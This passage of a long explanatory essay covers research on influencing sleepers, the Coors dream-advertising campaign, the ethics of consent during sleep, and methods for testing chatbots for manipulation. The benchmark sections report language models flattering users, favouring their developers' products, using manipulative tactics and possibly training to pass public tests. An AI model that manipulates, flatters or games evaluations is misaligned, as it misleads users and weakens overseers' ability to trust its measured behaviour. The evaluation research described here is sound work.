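Success at one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, researchers exposed sleeping smokers to foul odours to create an aversion to cigarettes, whatever the smokers dreamed about. The smokers cut down afterwards, and the effect was larger outside the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams. Yet Tom's Guide's *They are coming for your dreams* presents the experiment as a success for dream incubation, which means getting people to dream about a chosen topic.

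### The stages of sleep and what a sleeper can process

Researchers tell the stages of sleep apart mainly by recording the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Sleep onset, or N1, is the drift from waking into sleep, when people often see brief, vivid images of things they have just been doing. Stage 2, or N2, is deeper but still fairly light. Slow-wave sleep, or N3, is the deepest stage. N1, N2 and N3 together are called non-REM sleep. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the eyes dart about, most other muscles are paralysed, and people have their most immersive and memorable dreams.

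A nap can include all four stages of sleep. For *Updating social evaluation during sleep*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded afternoon naps of about 70 minutes. People typically spent about three minutes in sleep onset, 34 in stage 2, 30 in slow-wave sleep and four in REM sleep.

The sleeping brain still responds to the outside world, but less than the waking brain does. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, relays most signals from the senses to the cortex and lets less through as sleep deepens. Smells can reach the cortex without this relay, as Cellini and Parma (2015) explain in a commentary on *Olfactory aversive conditioning during sleep reduces cigarette-smoking behavior*. Smells also tend not to wake people, which makes them useful in sleep experiments.

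Hearing a sentence is different from understanding it. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research by Strauss and Dehaene, who played spoken sums to people and recorded their brain activity. When people were awake and paying attention, their brains responded differently to correct and incorrect answers, but this difference mostly disappeared in stage 2 and REM sleep.

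### Changing the theme of a dream

People have tried to choose their dreams for thousands of years, usually by concentrating on a topic before going to sleep, but this doesn't work reliably. *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content* (Haar Horowitz, Konkoly and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies in which people silently repeated a question such as "Will I succeed on my exams?" as they fell asleep. They did dream about the topic, but no more often than they dreamed about other concerns, and no more often than on other nights. Some studies report success in over 70% of participants, but they had no control group, and people often dream about what is on their minds anyway.

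Targeted dream incubation works better because it keeps reminding people of the theme. A device detects that someone is falling asleep, wakes them after a few minutes, prompts them to say what was on their mind, reminds them of the theme and lets them fall back asleep. People who are falling asleep can still control their thoughts enough to follow an instruction, and they report each dream soon after the reminder.

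In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance* (2023), Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups and analysed results from 49 participants. Two groups napped for 45 minutes and two stayed awake with their eyes closed. In each pair, a recorded voice told one group to think of a tree and the other to observe their thoughts. Everyone then wrote a story that included the word "tree", listed alternative uses for a tree, and thought of verbs to go with 31 nouns, most of them connected with trees or nature. Raters judged how creative the answers were. The table shows creativity scores in standard deviations above or below the average for all participants.

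| Group | Reports mentioning a tree | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep, told to think of a tree | 70.3% | 0.79 |
| Asleep, told to observe thoughts | 1.4% | −0.07 |
| Awake, told to think of a tree | 52.4% | −0.32 |
| Awake, told to observe thoughts | 0% | −0.47 |

The effect on dreams is too large to be explained by chance. The evidence for an effect on creativity is weaker. People who napped with the tree theme scored clearly higher than each of the other groups on the combined measure, but on the separate tasks they clearly beat the other nappers only at finding verbs. The only measure of creativity from before the nap was people's own ratings of how creative they were. The tasks were also about trees, and eight of the 13 people in the group used something from their dream reports in their stories, so the group may have woken up with useful material rather than become more creative.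 But thinking about trees while awake didn't help nearly as much, so sleep seems to have contributed something.

Some of these "dreams" may be closer to waking thoughts. In the 2026 study, one person reported a teapot and "also the tree because I remembered I had to think of the tree", which sounds like someone following an instruction while half asleep.

The 2026 study, a small pilot, tested whether the theme would carry over into REM sleep. All 11 people in the analysis mentioned a tree at least once at sleep onset. Eight reached REM sleep, and four of those had a tree in their first REM dream, on average 24 minutes after their last sleep-onset report. One dreamed of a "space tree like a spaceship". After further reminders, seven of the eight had mentioned a tree in at least one REM dream. The pilot had no control group, and only one person scored the reports. Coincidence seems unlikely,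 because nappers in the 2023 experiment who heard no tree prompt rarely mentioned trees. But those reports came from sleep onset, and REM dreams may differ.

People can dream about a tree without liking trees more or believing anything new about them, and neither experiment tested for such changes. The method also depends on the sleeper's cooperation, since it repeatedly wakes people and asks them to think about the theme. The results therefore provide little evidence about recordings that simply play all night.

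### Strengthening a memory

While people sleep, their brains reactivate some of what they recently learned, which helps the memories last. In targeted memory reactivation, researchers try to influence which memories benefit. They pair a sound or smell with something a person learns while awake, then present the same cue again during sleep.

*What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* describes an experiment in which people smelled roses while they did memory tasks and again while they slept. According to *Reciprocal relationships between sleep and smell*, a smell from the learning session improves memory for facts if people smell it again in non-REM sleep, but not in REM sleep. A different smell doesn't help. Researchers have since used the method to strengthen memories of facts, skills and emotional experiences (Carbone and Diekelmann, 2024, *An update on recent advances in targeted memory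 reactivation during sleep*).

The method doesn't give researchers general control over memory. *Sleep reactivation did not boost suppression-induced forgetting* reports a failed attempt to use the method to help people forget word pairs they had tried to suppress.

In *Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep* (2015), Hu, Antony and colleagues applied the method to prejudice. They measured bias in 40 white participants with the implicit association test, in which people sort faces and words as quickly as they can using two buttons. The test counts it as a gender bias if someone sorts faster when women's faces share a button with words about art rather than words about science. Another version measured racial bias. A score of zero means no bias.

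Participants then trained for about half an hour by responding to pairings that went against the stereotypes, such as a woman's face with a science word. One sound followed correct responses in the gender training and another followed those in the racial training. The average bias score fell from 0.56 to 0.34. While participants napped, the researchers replayed only one of the sounds during slow-wave sleep. After the nap, the bias linked to the replayed sound had fallen further, while the other had not changed. A week later, the bias linked to the replayed sound was still about as low as it had been just before the nap, but the other had risen.

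At most, the sound helped preserve training that people had completed while awake, but it did not teach them anything new. Even the original one-week result is weaker than it first appears. The bias linked to the replayed sound was lower than at the start of the experiment and the other bias was not, but the difference between the two changes could have been due to chance.

*Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep: A failure to replicate* (Humiston and Wamsley, 2019) repeated the experiment with 31 students, using tasks and sounds that Hu and colleagues provided. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The table shows the average bias scores.

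| Type of bias | Before training | Before nap | After nap | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound replayed during sleep | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Sound not replayed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Replaying the sound had no detectable benefit, and the bias it was supposed to reduce rose slightly after the nap. The margins of error for the two studies don't overlap, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance. When Humiston and Wamsley combined both studies, they estimated an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, which they thought would have little practical use. FORRT's *Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Humiston and Wamsley's study as the only attempt to repeat the original.

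The evidence that memory reactivation helps ordinary learning comes from many other experiments, so the failed replication doesn't discredit the technique in general. But giving up a stereotype is different from remembering a word list, because the stereotype has been reinforced for years and everyday life may go on reinforcing it after the experiment ends. Neither study had a group that skipped the training, so even the drop in bias before the nap could partly reflect practice with the test.

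### Changing a preference

The best evidence that cues during sleep can affect what people choose comes from an experiment on snacks. Ai, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Promoting subjective preferences in simple economic choices during nap*, asked 92 people how much they would pay for each of 60 familiar snacks. They heard each snack's name while looking at it. Forty-seven then took a nap, and the researchers played the names of eight snacks during stage 2 sleep. The other 45 heard the names while awake.

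The nappers raised their bids for the snacks they had heard named by 8.3% more than their bids for comparable snacks, or roughly 0.6 yuan on an average first bid of about 7 yuan. Among people who stayed awake, the difference was 3.5%. Participants also chose between pairs of snacks for which they had originally bid similar amounts. Nappers picked the named snack 59.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for those who stayed awake, where 50% would mean no preference.

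Hearing the names changed about one choice in ten. The snacks were familiar and people had little reason to care which one they got, so a small influence could change their choice. The researchers tested people soon after the nap, so the study doesn't show whether the preference would have lasted until they next went shopping.

A related experiment found no such benefit. In *Modulating social learning-induced evaluation updating during human sleep*, people learned what their peers thought of various snacks, and researchers then used cues during non-REM sleep to reactivate those memories. The peers' influence grew overnight, but no more for the cued snacks than for the others. An earlier attempt to influence trust between people with sleep cues, mentioned in the paper, also had no effect. Hearing a snack's name may bring it to mind more easily without making other people's opinions of it more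 persuasive.

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues went further and tried to change what people thought of a person. Participants memorised the faces and names of two women, each with five good and five bad character traits. The researchers chose faces that other people had rated as unattractive. During slow-wave sleep, an artificial voice repeated one of the names together with positive words that had not been on the list, such as "honest" or "patient". Of the 106 people in the analysis, 76 heard a name with positive words and 30 heard only a name.

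After the nap, people rated the woman whose name they had heard with praise as more likeable than the other woman (4.2 points against 3.6). They were also more willing to get to know her, and 78% chose her over the other to decide how to divide some money. They remembered more of the good traits they had learned about her before the nap and fewer of the bad ones. Nobody recalled any of the words the voice had spoken.

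Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing an attitude without training people while they are awake. The differences are moderate, around 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations for most attitude measures. Which woman was praised varied at random, so the result can't be due to one of them being more likeable. Hearing a woman's name without praise did not make people picture her face as more attractive.

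But this is a single study of young Chinese adults judging two strangers, and the researchers did not test people again later. No group heard neutral or negative words, so the researchers can't say whether the words' positive meaning caused the effect. They also can't tell whether the sleepers learned something new or whether the voice mainly revived the good traits they had already memorised. Given the failed replication of the bias experiment, another laboratory should repeat this one before anyone relies on it. Zhao and colleagues warn that political propagandists or advertisers could try to misuse the technique.

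### Creating an aversion with smells

In conditioning, something neutral or pleasant occurs together with something unpleasant until the first produces a reaction by itself. Cellini and Parma describe a 2012 experiment in which Anat Arzi and her co-authors conditioned sleeping people by pairing tones with pleasant or foul smells. The sleepers began to sniff more deeply at tones that had accompanied pleasant smells, even when no smell followed, and still did so after waking.

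In *Olfactory aversive conditioning during sleep reduces cigarette-smoking behavior* (2014), Arzi, Holtzman and colleagues then tried to reduce smoking in 66 smokers who wanted to quit. In a single session, they paired the smell of cigarettes with very unpleasant smells. Participants logged their cigarettes in a diary for the week before and the week after.

| When the smells were paired | Change in smoking |
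|---|---|
| Stage 2 sleep | 34.4% fewer cigarettes |
| REM sleep | 11.9% fewer cigarettes |
| Awake | No significant reduction |

Someone who smokes 15 cigarettes a day would smoke about ten after a 34.4% reduction. Foul smells alone and the two smells presented separately had less effect, which suggests that the pairing mattered and not just the unpleasant night. But results varied greatly between people. In the stage 2 group, the standard deviation was 30.1 percentage points, nearly as large as the average reduction, so some people probably cut down very little.

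The smokers recorded their own cigarettes in diaries, and people who want to quit may undercount. But that wouldn't easily explain the difference between the people conditioned asleep and those conditioned awake, because both groups wanted to quit and kept diaries. A bigger worry is that the effect might be brief. The reduction lasted for several days, and Cellini and Parma want researchers to follow smokers for six to 12 months. They cite an experiment on awake people in which the effects of learning from unpleasant smells remained after a week but were gone after eight weeks.

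There is also little independent evidence. *Conditioning of the Cortisol Awakening Response in Healthy Men* notes that the same research group carried out this series of sleep conditioning studies, and calls the reduction in smoking modest. Arzi herself said more research was needed to find out whether the method could help people quit, according to WebMD's *Sleep Off Addiction to Cigarettes?* (2014). Another team presented the smell of alcohol by itself during non-REM sleep to weaken patients' reaction to it. This did not reduce craving in people dependent on alcohol, according to the full title of *Exposure to Olfactory Alcohol Cues During Non-rapid Eye Movement Sleep*. The study didn't pair the alcohol with a foul smell, so it isn't a replication, but it shows that a smell during sleep doesn't automatically change a habit.

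An aversion is also different from a belief. A smoker could lose some of his appetite for cigarettes without changing his mind about whether smoking is harmful.

### Talking with people who know they are dreaming

Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming and may be able to decide what to do next. They can't speak or wave, because REM sleep paralyses most of their muscles, but they can still move their eyes. They can send signals from inside a dream by moving their eyes in a code agreed beforehand.

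Konkoly and colleagues used this to hold short exchanges with dreamers at four laboratories in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Some of the 36 participants were experienced lucid dreamers, and others learned to dream lucidly for the study. Before going to sleep, they all practised receiving questions and signalling answers, but they didn't know which questions they would be asked. In one exchange, a researcher asked a sleeping 19-year-old what eight minus six was. He signalled two by moving his eyes left and right twice, and gave the same answer when the researcher repeated the question.

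The researchers asked 158 questions after dreamers had signalled that they were lucid.

| Response | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 18.4% |
| Incorrect | 3.2% |
| Unclear | 17.7% |
| None | 60.1% |

Most questions got no answer, and all the correct answers came from only six people. But clear answers were right far more often than wrong, and three independent experts checked the sleep recordings. Four laboratories also got similar results using somewhat different methods, which makes the finding more reliable than if it had come from a single laboratory.

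Dreamers who showed no sign of being lucid almost never responded. In 379 attempts, the researchers recorded one correct answer and one incorrect one.

Even the lucid dreamers didn't always take in or remember what they heard. One German participant answered "four minus zero" correctly but later said he had heard "four plus zero". Others woke up with no memory of the exchange. Nobody tried to persuade them of anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would be easier to influence than people who are awake. They could still reason to some extent, which might help them question a false claim, and they might forget the claim by morning.

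### Whether a sleeper can learn a new belief

None of these experiments shows that an ordinary sleeper can learn complex new verbal information, such as an argument or a story, and know it after waking. In 1956, Charles Simon and William Emmons played material to people whose brain activity confirmed they were asleep, and the participants couldn't recall it. Participants in the 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues didn't remember even single words. Their attitudes may still have changed, so a failure to remember doesn't prove that the words had no effect. But a vague liking for someone is much simpler than a belief such as "tea cures colds", which requires the sleeper to combine several ideas in the right relation. The experiment with spoken sums suggests that sleeping people mostly can't do this.

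This is a serious obstacle to persuading sleepers with a chatbot's arguments. Chatbots are most persuasive when they make many factual claims, and people have to understand those claims for them to work. A recording of such arguments played overnight would probably just be noise to the listener, or wake them up.

A cue during sleep might also help preserve a false claim that someone accepted while awake, as it can preserve true information. None of the experiments described here tested this, and the failed replication of the bias study is a reason to doubt that such a cue would have much effect on beliefs about the world. The person would still have learned the false claim while awake, when they had a chance to question it.

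### What the participants knew

The lucid dreamers were fully informed volunteers who had practised the task. In the dream incubation experiments, the researchers said they were studying rest and "cognitive flexibility", but the recorded voice openly told participants what to think about.

The smokers may not have been told how the treatment was meant to work, but they wanted the result. According to *Neural Dynamics of Associative Learning during Human Sleep*, people in the earlier experiment with tones and smells agreed to take part without knowing its specific aims.

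The experiments on bias and on attitudes to strangers relied most on people not noticing the cues. Participants had consented to the research, but the researchers excluded anyone who reported hearing the sounds during the nap. Humiston and Wamsley also asked people afterwards what they thought the study was for and whether they had expected sounds in their sleep. So if the attitude effect found by Zhao and colleagues is real, it doesn't seem to require the sleeper to know what is happening.

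These people slept in a laboratory, wearing electrodes, while staff watched their brain activity and stopped the sounds if they began to wake. Even so, Zhao and colleagues excluded 28 of their 138 participants for too little slow-wave sleep, and Humiston and Wamsley excluded seven people who had heard the sound. The effects could be smaller or absent in an ordinary bedroom.

It is also unclear whether cues can influence people against their wishes. Cellini and Parma point out that every smoker in the 2014 experiment wanted to quit, and that motivation seems to affect which memories sleep strengthens. The snack experiment favoured foods people already knew. The participants who heard a stranger praised had memorised both good and bad traits of hers, but they had first learned about her that day, so they had no long-standing dislike to overcome. A harder test would be to try the foul smells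 on smokers who don't intend to quit.

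## Advertising in dreams and the question of consent

The volunteers in the sleep experiments had agreed to take part in research, and nobody was trying to sell them anything. In early 2021, the brewer Molson Coors tried to make people dream about its beer. This is the best-documented attempt to advertise in dreams, though much of the documentation comes from the company and its advertising agency.

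### What Coors did

A rival brewer had exclusive rights to advertise beer during the Super Bowl, the American football final, so Coors made a 90-second film for people to watch at bedtime. Molson Coors' *Coors Light and Coors Seltzer’s Big Game ad will air in your dreams* describes a shimmering figure flying around mountains and streams, cans bouncing down stairs, and a talking fish holding a Coors Light. According to Muse by Clios, people were supposed to watch the film three times and then play an eight-hour soundtrack while they slept. In its press release, Coors Light promised to "shape and compel your subconscious". It called the method targeted dream incubation, but the public version had no device to detect when someone was falling asleep and remind them of the theme.

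Coors first tried the film on 18 people in Los Angeles, with help from the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett. One participant, the travel writer Bobbi Gould, had answered an online notice in which a "big brand looking for willing sleepers" offered $1,000. She wore electrodes, watched the film and slept to the soundtrack. In The Hustle's *Are advertisers going to infiltrate our dreams?*, she recalls dreaming that she was jumping around on a pogo stick with Coors products, and that she was dropping cans from a plane onto a cheering crowd.

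Five of the 18 reported dreaming about Coors. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 51%. There was no comparison group, and spending the night in a warehouse with beer marketers might itself have caused dreams about beer. Twelve of the participants were paid actors, according to The New Daily's *Scientists call for new laws to protect our dreams from advertising*. They had a reason to give lively accounts of their dreams on camera.

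DDB, the agency behind the campaign, later entered it for an advertising award, claiming 31,116 participants and an 8% rise in sales (Cannes Lions, *Big Game Dream*, 2021). In its entry in another category (Cannes Lions, 2021), DDB says that hundreds of thousands of people tried the experience and that the sleep study had 25 participants. Harrigan, in *Would your dream like fries with that?*, reports that sales stayed roughly level. Even if sales did rise, the campaign also ran ordinary advertisements on television and social media, so the rise can't be attributed to dreams. DDB also claims 1.37 billion "earned impressions", a measure of publicity. That is about 44,000 for each of the 31,116 participants, so the campaign reached people mainly while they were awake.

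### The open letter and Barrett's reply

In June 2021, the sleep researchers Robert Stickgold, Antonio Zadra and Adam Haar Horowitz published an open letter calling for new rules to keep advertisers out of people's dreams. Marlan (2022), in *The Nightmare of Dream Advertising*, counts 35 other signatories, for a total of 38, though news reports often said 40. The researchers objected to using dreams to sell an addictive substance. They also feared that smart speakers would one day play advertisements overnight without permission. Stickgold imagined companies buying 2:30 a.m. advertising slots on bedroom speakers, according to Dazed's *Advertisers are now trying to hijack our dreams to sell us things*.

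The letter also named Microsoft, Sony and Burger King. Microsoft's project recorded the dreams of professional gamers who had played its new Xbox console just before sleeping. Burger King claimed that one of its burgers was "clinically proven" to cause nightmares and made them 3.5 times as common. Marlan's article reports that there were 50 participants, half of whom ate the burger, and that seven of the eaters had a nightmare compared with two of the others. Chance could explain a difference that small. But Marlan's *Branding Dreams* gives the number of participants as 100. Even if the burger did cause nightmares, disturbing someone's sleep is different from putting an advertisement into their dream.

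Barrett replied that the letter misdescribed the Coors campaign. According to the letter, Coors planned to alter the dreams of nearly 100 million Super Bowl viewers, but Gizmodo's *No, Brands Can’t Target Ads At Your Dreams* explains that the film ran on the company's website, where people had to look for it. Barrett had tried and failed to talk Coors out of phrases such as "implanting dreams", and thought sleep researchers should have recognised them as publicity. She also argued that incubation works only if dreamers concentrate on what they want to dream about.

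She was right about the campaign's reach, though Coors had invited the misunderstanding. Her point about concentration fits the experiments in which people dreamed of trees after a voice told them to think of one. But it doesn't apply to every kind of influence during sleep. Some nappers came to prefer certain snacks without concentrating on wanting them, and others came to like a stranger after a voice praised her, again without concentrating on it.

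Barrett told Molson Coors that dream advertising "certainly seems to work". She later told The Hustle there was little evidence that it would be nearly as effective as advertising to people who are awake. Both statements can be true, because an ad could make people dream about beer without making them buy it.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Barrett had consulted for Coors, while Haar Horowitz had helped to invent Dormio, a wearable device for targeted dream incubation, and had an interest in protecting the method's reputation. Haar Horowitz doesn't reject every commercial use, however. In Discover's *The Ethics and Tech of Dream Seeding*, he asks why a language-learning app such as Duolingo shouldn't use dream incubation.

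### The survey of marketers

The often-repeated figure that 77% of marketers planned to use dream advertising comes from *Did Covid Kill the Techlash?* (Charney and Kawles, 2021), a report for the New York branch of the American Marketing Association. The report draws on an online survey of 411 marketers and 506 consumers.

The claim grew as people repeated it. Marlan described the marketers as "400 companies". In a radio interview carried by LAist, Stickgold said that 77% of advertising agencies and marketing groups hoped to start using "this type of dream incubation". But the respondents were individuals, and 77% of them said they would "deploy more" dream technology in the next three years, though hardly any of them can have been using it already.

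The survey report also defines dream technology loosely, as playing advertisements right before people sleep to influence their dreams. The definition doesn't require sensors or sounds during sleep, so a marketer who planned to run ordinary advertisements late in the evening might have counted that as dream technology.

The best reason to doubt the figure is that marketers gave similar answers about the other technologies in the survey. Between 75% and 80% said they would deploy more of each of the eight others, including augmented reality (80%), AI assistants (78%) and smart speakers (76%). Answers this similar probably reflect general enthusiasm rather than actual plans. Researchers sometimes add an invented product to a questionnaire to identify people who say yes to everything, and the question about dream technology may have had the same effect unintentionally. Charney and Kawles themselves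 call the result "startling" and "curious".

The three years ended in 2024. In a later Tom's Guide article, the examples of companies that have tried the technique are still Coors, Burger King and Xbox. This is weak evidence, since companies might keep such campaigns quiet, but nothing in the article suggests that three-quarters of marketers followed through.

### What AI could add

All participants in the Coors campaign got the same film and soundtrack. An AI system could in principle choose different sounds for each sleeper and change them from night to night. The table separates what products and studies have done from what is still conjecture.

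| Part of the system | What exists | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting sleep | Dormio senses sleep onset; Google's Nest Hub tracks breathing at night; laboratories record sleep stages, as in the 2026 tree study | Home devices that time advertisements to a sleep stage |
| Making personal audio | Dormio plays a message the user has recorded; in a 2025 study, an artificial voice praised a stranger to sleepers | Cues that a language model writes for one sleeper, and that work better than standard ones |
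| Learning from dream reports | Dormio records what people say when it wakes them | A model that uses those reports to choose the next cue |
| Adjusting cues overnight | Dormio times its own prompts; laboratory staff stop the sounds if a sleeper stirs | A model that changes the message according to how the sleeper reacts |

Each part has at least a partial precedent, but none of the studies or campaigns described here combined them under the control of an AI model. The MIT Media Lab says that Haar Horowitz, who now runs a company called DUST, treats sleep hours as "a space to design and influence thought", but this describes an ambition and does not show that such a combination works.

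The same cue can work better in one stage of sleep than in another, as the foul smells did in the smoking experiment. The researchers used electrodes to detect the stage, and a bedside device that misjudged it could lose much of the effect. Personalizing the audio may not help much, because tailoring arguments to people who were awake made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, and a sleeper takes in far less.

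Learning which cues work could be the most useful addition for an advertiser, but it would be slow for any one person. In the snack experiment, the cue changed about one choice in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the usual standard of evidence, a system would need to observe about 220 choices, which would take more than seven months at one choice a day. A company with thousands of users could observe that many in a day, so it could quickly learn which cues work on average, though not which work on a particular person.

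The company would also need to know what people chose. A user's dream reports wouldn't show what she bought, but a company that both plays the sounds and takes her shopping orders could connect the sounds to the orders. If it let a model keep whichever sounds led to more orders, the model might end up using cues that no employee had chosen or even heard.

### Whether a sleeper can consent

Sceptics and critics disagree about how well such cues would work. One argument against using them secretly is supposed to hold even if they barely work:

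1. A sleeping person can't reliably notice, question or refuse a message.
2. Consent that someone gives while awake covers only what they were told.
3. So anyone who plays an undisclosed message to influence a sleeper does so without consent, at a time when the sleeper can't object.
4. Trying to influence someone in this way is manipulative, however small the effect.
5. So undisclosed influence during sleep is manipulative even if it is weak.

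The first premise is mostly true. Some lucid dreamers have answered questions while dreaming, but they had practised and wanted to take part. Stickgold told The Hustle that awake people can filter out advertisements, whereas the sleeping brain assumes that whatever is activated comes from within. Sleepers probably can't follow a chatbot's arguments, but they may still respond to a brand name they already know.

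The second premise depends on what counts as telling someone. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough. In the marketing survey, 58% of consumers claimed to have read at least one company's terms in full, and Charney and Kawles suspect that even this is exaggerated. But a person doesn't have to know every detail in advance to consent. Volunteers in sleep experiments often agree to take part without knowing which sounds they will hear. People can consent to a purpose and leave the details to someone else, provided that person keeps to the purpose.

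Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute. If manipulation has to succeed, a sound that changes nothing isn't manipulation, though playing it can still be a manipulative practice. A critic might add that few people call it manipulative when shops play music to put customers in the mood to buy. But a sleeper, unlike a shopper, can't notice the sound, wonder why it is playing or leave.

A weak effect could also matter if it reached enough people. An estimated 40 million Americans had a smart speaker in the bedroom, according to the letter. If an overnight message changed what one in a thousand of them bought, it would affect 40,000 people, none of whom could tell that it had affected them.

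Three invented cases show how far the argument reaches.

Suppose a free sleep app shows a mattress company's logo at bedtime. This is ordinary advertising, because the user is awake and can see it. If the app also plays the company's jingle during deep sleep without telling her, that is wrong under the argument from consent. But the argument gives no reason to object if the app explains exactly what it will play and when, and she accepts in return for a free subscription. Horowitz, Maes and Carr wrote in *A Dream Engineering Ethic* that "Your dream is your own, always" (quoted in Darnov, 2023, *Do Humans Dream of Electric Ads?*), but an owner can also rent out what she owns. Anyone who thinks the bargain is still wrong needs a different objection, such as that the company is exploiting people who can't afford to pay.

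AI makes this case harder because nobody can tell the user in March what she will hear in June if a model writes new cues every night. The app could limit the model to sounds she has approved, or record everything it plays so that she can check it in the morning. With a recording, she could discover a message she hadn't agreed to, but only after it had played while she slept.

A man with a recurring nightmare works out a better ending with his therapist and practises imagining it while a particular chord plays. A device then repeats the chord while he sleeps. He can't refuse it then, but he knows what it is for, helped choose the ending and can stop the treatment the next day. This isn't manipulative, even if the therapist changes the volume or timing without asking him each night. It would become manipulative if the device's maker used his dream reports to choose advertisements for sleeping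 pills and played them after the chord, because he agreed only to have his nightmares treated.

Suppose a woman lets her smart speaker play advertisements overnight in exchange for cheaper music streaming. Her husband, asleep beside her, hasn't agreed to this. The sound reaches him too, so her consent doesn't make the advertisements acceptable. If she played vocabulary recordings instead, he could fairly complain about the noise, but she wouldn't be manipulating him, because she isn't trying to change what he thinks or does. An advertiser wants to influence anyone who might buy the product, including him. Earphones would solve the problem, as would getting his consent, though a visiting child might not understand enough to give it.

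### Why sceptics expect little from dream advertising

Sceptics reply that companies have little reason to do any of this, because advertising to people who are awake is cheaper and works better. Tore Nielsen, who directs a dream laboratory in Montreal, told The Hustle it wasn't realistic to expect advertisers to manipulate dreams, especially against someone's will. When Gizmodo asked advertising and data experts what tracking people in their dreams would be worth, they answered "zero dollars". One of them, Don Marti, said advertisers couldn't measure whether a dreamer had responded to an advertisement or even understood it.

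This kind of scare has a precedent. In the 1950s, the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing hidden messages during films. As Harrigan recounts, Vicary admitted that he had faked the study, and later research found that such messages had almost no effect. Like Vicary, Coors had a commercial reason to exaggerate its power over people's minds, and its critics helped spread the claim.

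The snack and smoking experiments fit the sceptics' view less well, because in both the cues worked better on sleeping people than on waking ones. But in the snack experiment, the waking cue was only a repeated name. A real advertisement can also show the product, mention a discount and include a button to buy it, so a sleep cue that works better than a repeated name might still work less well than an ordinary advertisement.

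The cost argument is strong for anything like the Coors trial. If all 18 participants received the same fee as Gould, Coors paid $3,600 for each person who dreamed about its beer, before the cost of the film and equipment. The argument is much weaker for a speaker already in the bedroom, where playing one more sound costs almost nothing. In that case, a company would have more to fear from customers finding out than from the cost. In the marketing survey, 71% of consumers said they would be less likely to buy from a firm that sold their data without consent. Secret advertisements in the bedroom would probably anger them at least as much, and one overnight phone recording could expose the scheme.

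## Testing for and detecting manipulation

Manipulation in a chat leaves a written record, but that record may look like ordinary help. Researchers look for manipulation by asking a model fixed questions, having it talk with simulated users, running trials with people, monitoring live conversations and auditing stored ones. These methods measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

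### Fixed questions

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for six "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own interests. They include sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, and "sneaking", which means changing a text's meaning while rephrasing it. The researchers put 660 questions to each of 14 models, and language models acting as judges found the pattern being tested for in 48% of answers. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

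A test like this is cheap to run and gives every model the same questions, so it is useful for comparing models. The researchers wrote the questions to provoke manipulation, so the results don't show that half of ordinary replies are manipulative. In one question, a lonely person who has had a rough day asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while, and a warm answer could count against the chatbot. Another asks for an essay in praise of starvation diets. Writing that essay would be harmful, but it would mislead other people, not the person who asked for it.

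The judges were most reliable on harmful text such as that essay, the category that has least to do with manipulation. They agreed almost perfectly with human annotators there, scoring 0.90 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.42 to 0.56 on sneaking, and one judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.27 on sycophancy. Gemini also seemed to judge Google's own models more leniently for brand bias.

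The models in the study are now old, and the questions are public. Kran and colleagues suggest that developers should train their models against the test. This might remove the behaviour, or it might only teach models to answer these questions well. The test also takes only one answer to each question, so it misses anything that builds up over a conversation.

### Simulated users

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. It scored 48,540 conversations on 809 measures, which cover learning and health as well as manipulation. In tests for harmful behaviour, the models avoided it only 53.1% of the time. The study's automated judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of a sample of cases, compared with about half for guessing.

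A simulated user may not react as a person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with one that a simulator wrote from the same starting point. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator built on one of OpenAI's GPT‑6 models pushed back after 27.1% of each.

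That simulator's replies depended on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a mistaken belief, the simulator objected 58% of the time, even though it was playing the person who held the belief, while real users objected 12% of the time. A test with this simulator could therefore make flattery look less effective than it is. Simulators built on two Claude models responded to disagreement more like people do, although they pushed back too often overall. Huang used language models to judge who was right, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

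The choice of simulator seems to matter less when researchers are only counting what the chatbot does. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, found nearly the same rates with three simulators, such as 38% to 42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But in the Google DeepMind study, Gemini used more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real ones, so such counts are better for ranking models than for predicting how they will treat people.

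Six turns is also much shorter than the conversations that worry clinicians. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests should reflect the way vulnerable people use chatbots, including very long exchanges and emotional subjects that general collections of chat logs don't cover.

### Trials with people

Akbulut and colleagues point out that a manipulation attempt succeeds only if it changes the person, and no benchmark can show whether it did. In their trial, the number of tactics a model used was a poor guide to how much it influenced people. A trial can also detect influence that involves no recognisable tactic.

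Trials are slow and expensive, though. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies in three countries to test one model, and a developer may replace a model before such studies are finished. Averages can also obscure effects on the people most at risk. If a chatbot shifted the views of only 2% of people by 40 points each, the average would rise by 0.8 points, less than the margin of error in the large trials that compared AI with human persuaders. Researchers could look for such people separately, but they would need to know beforehand how they differ from everyone else, and ethics rules may exclude the most vulnerable from the trial.

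### Monitors and false alarms

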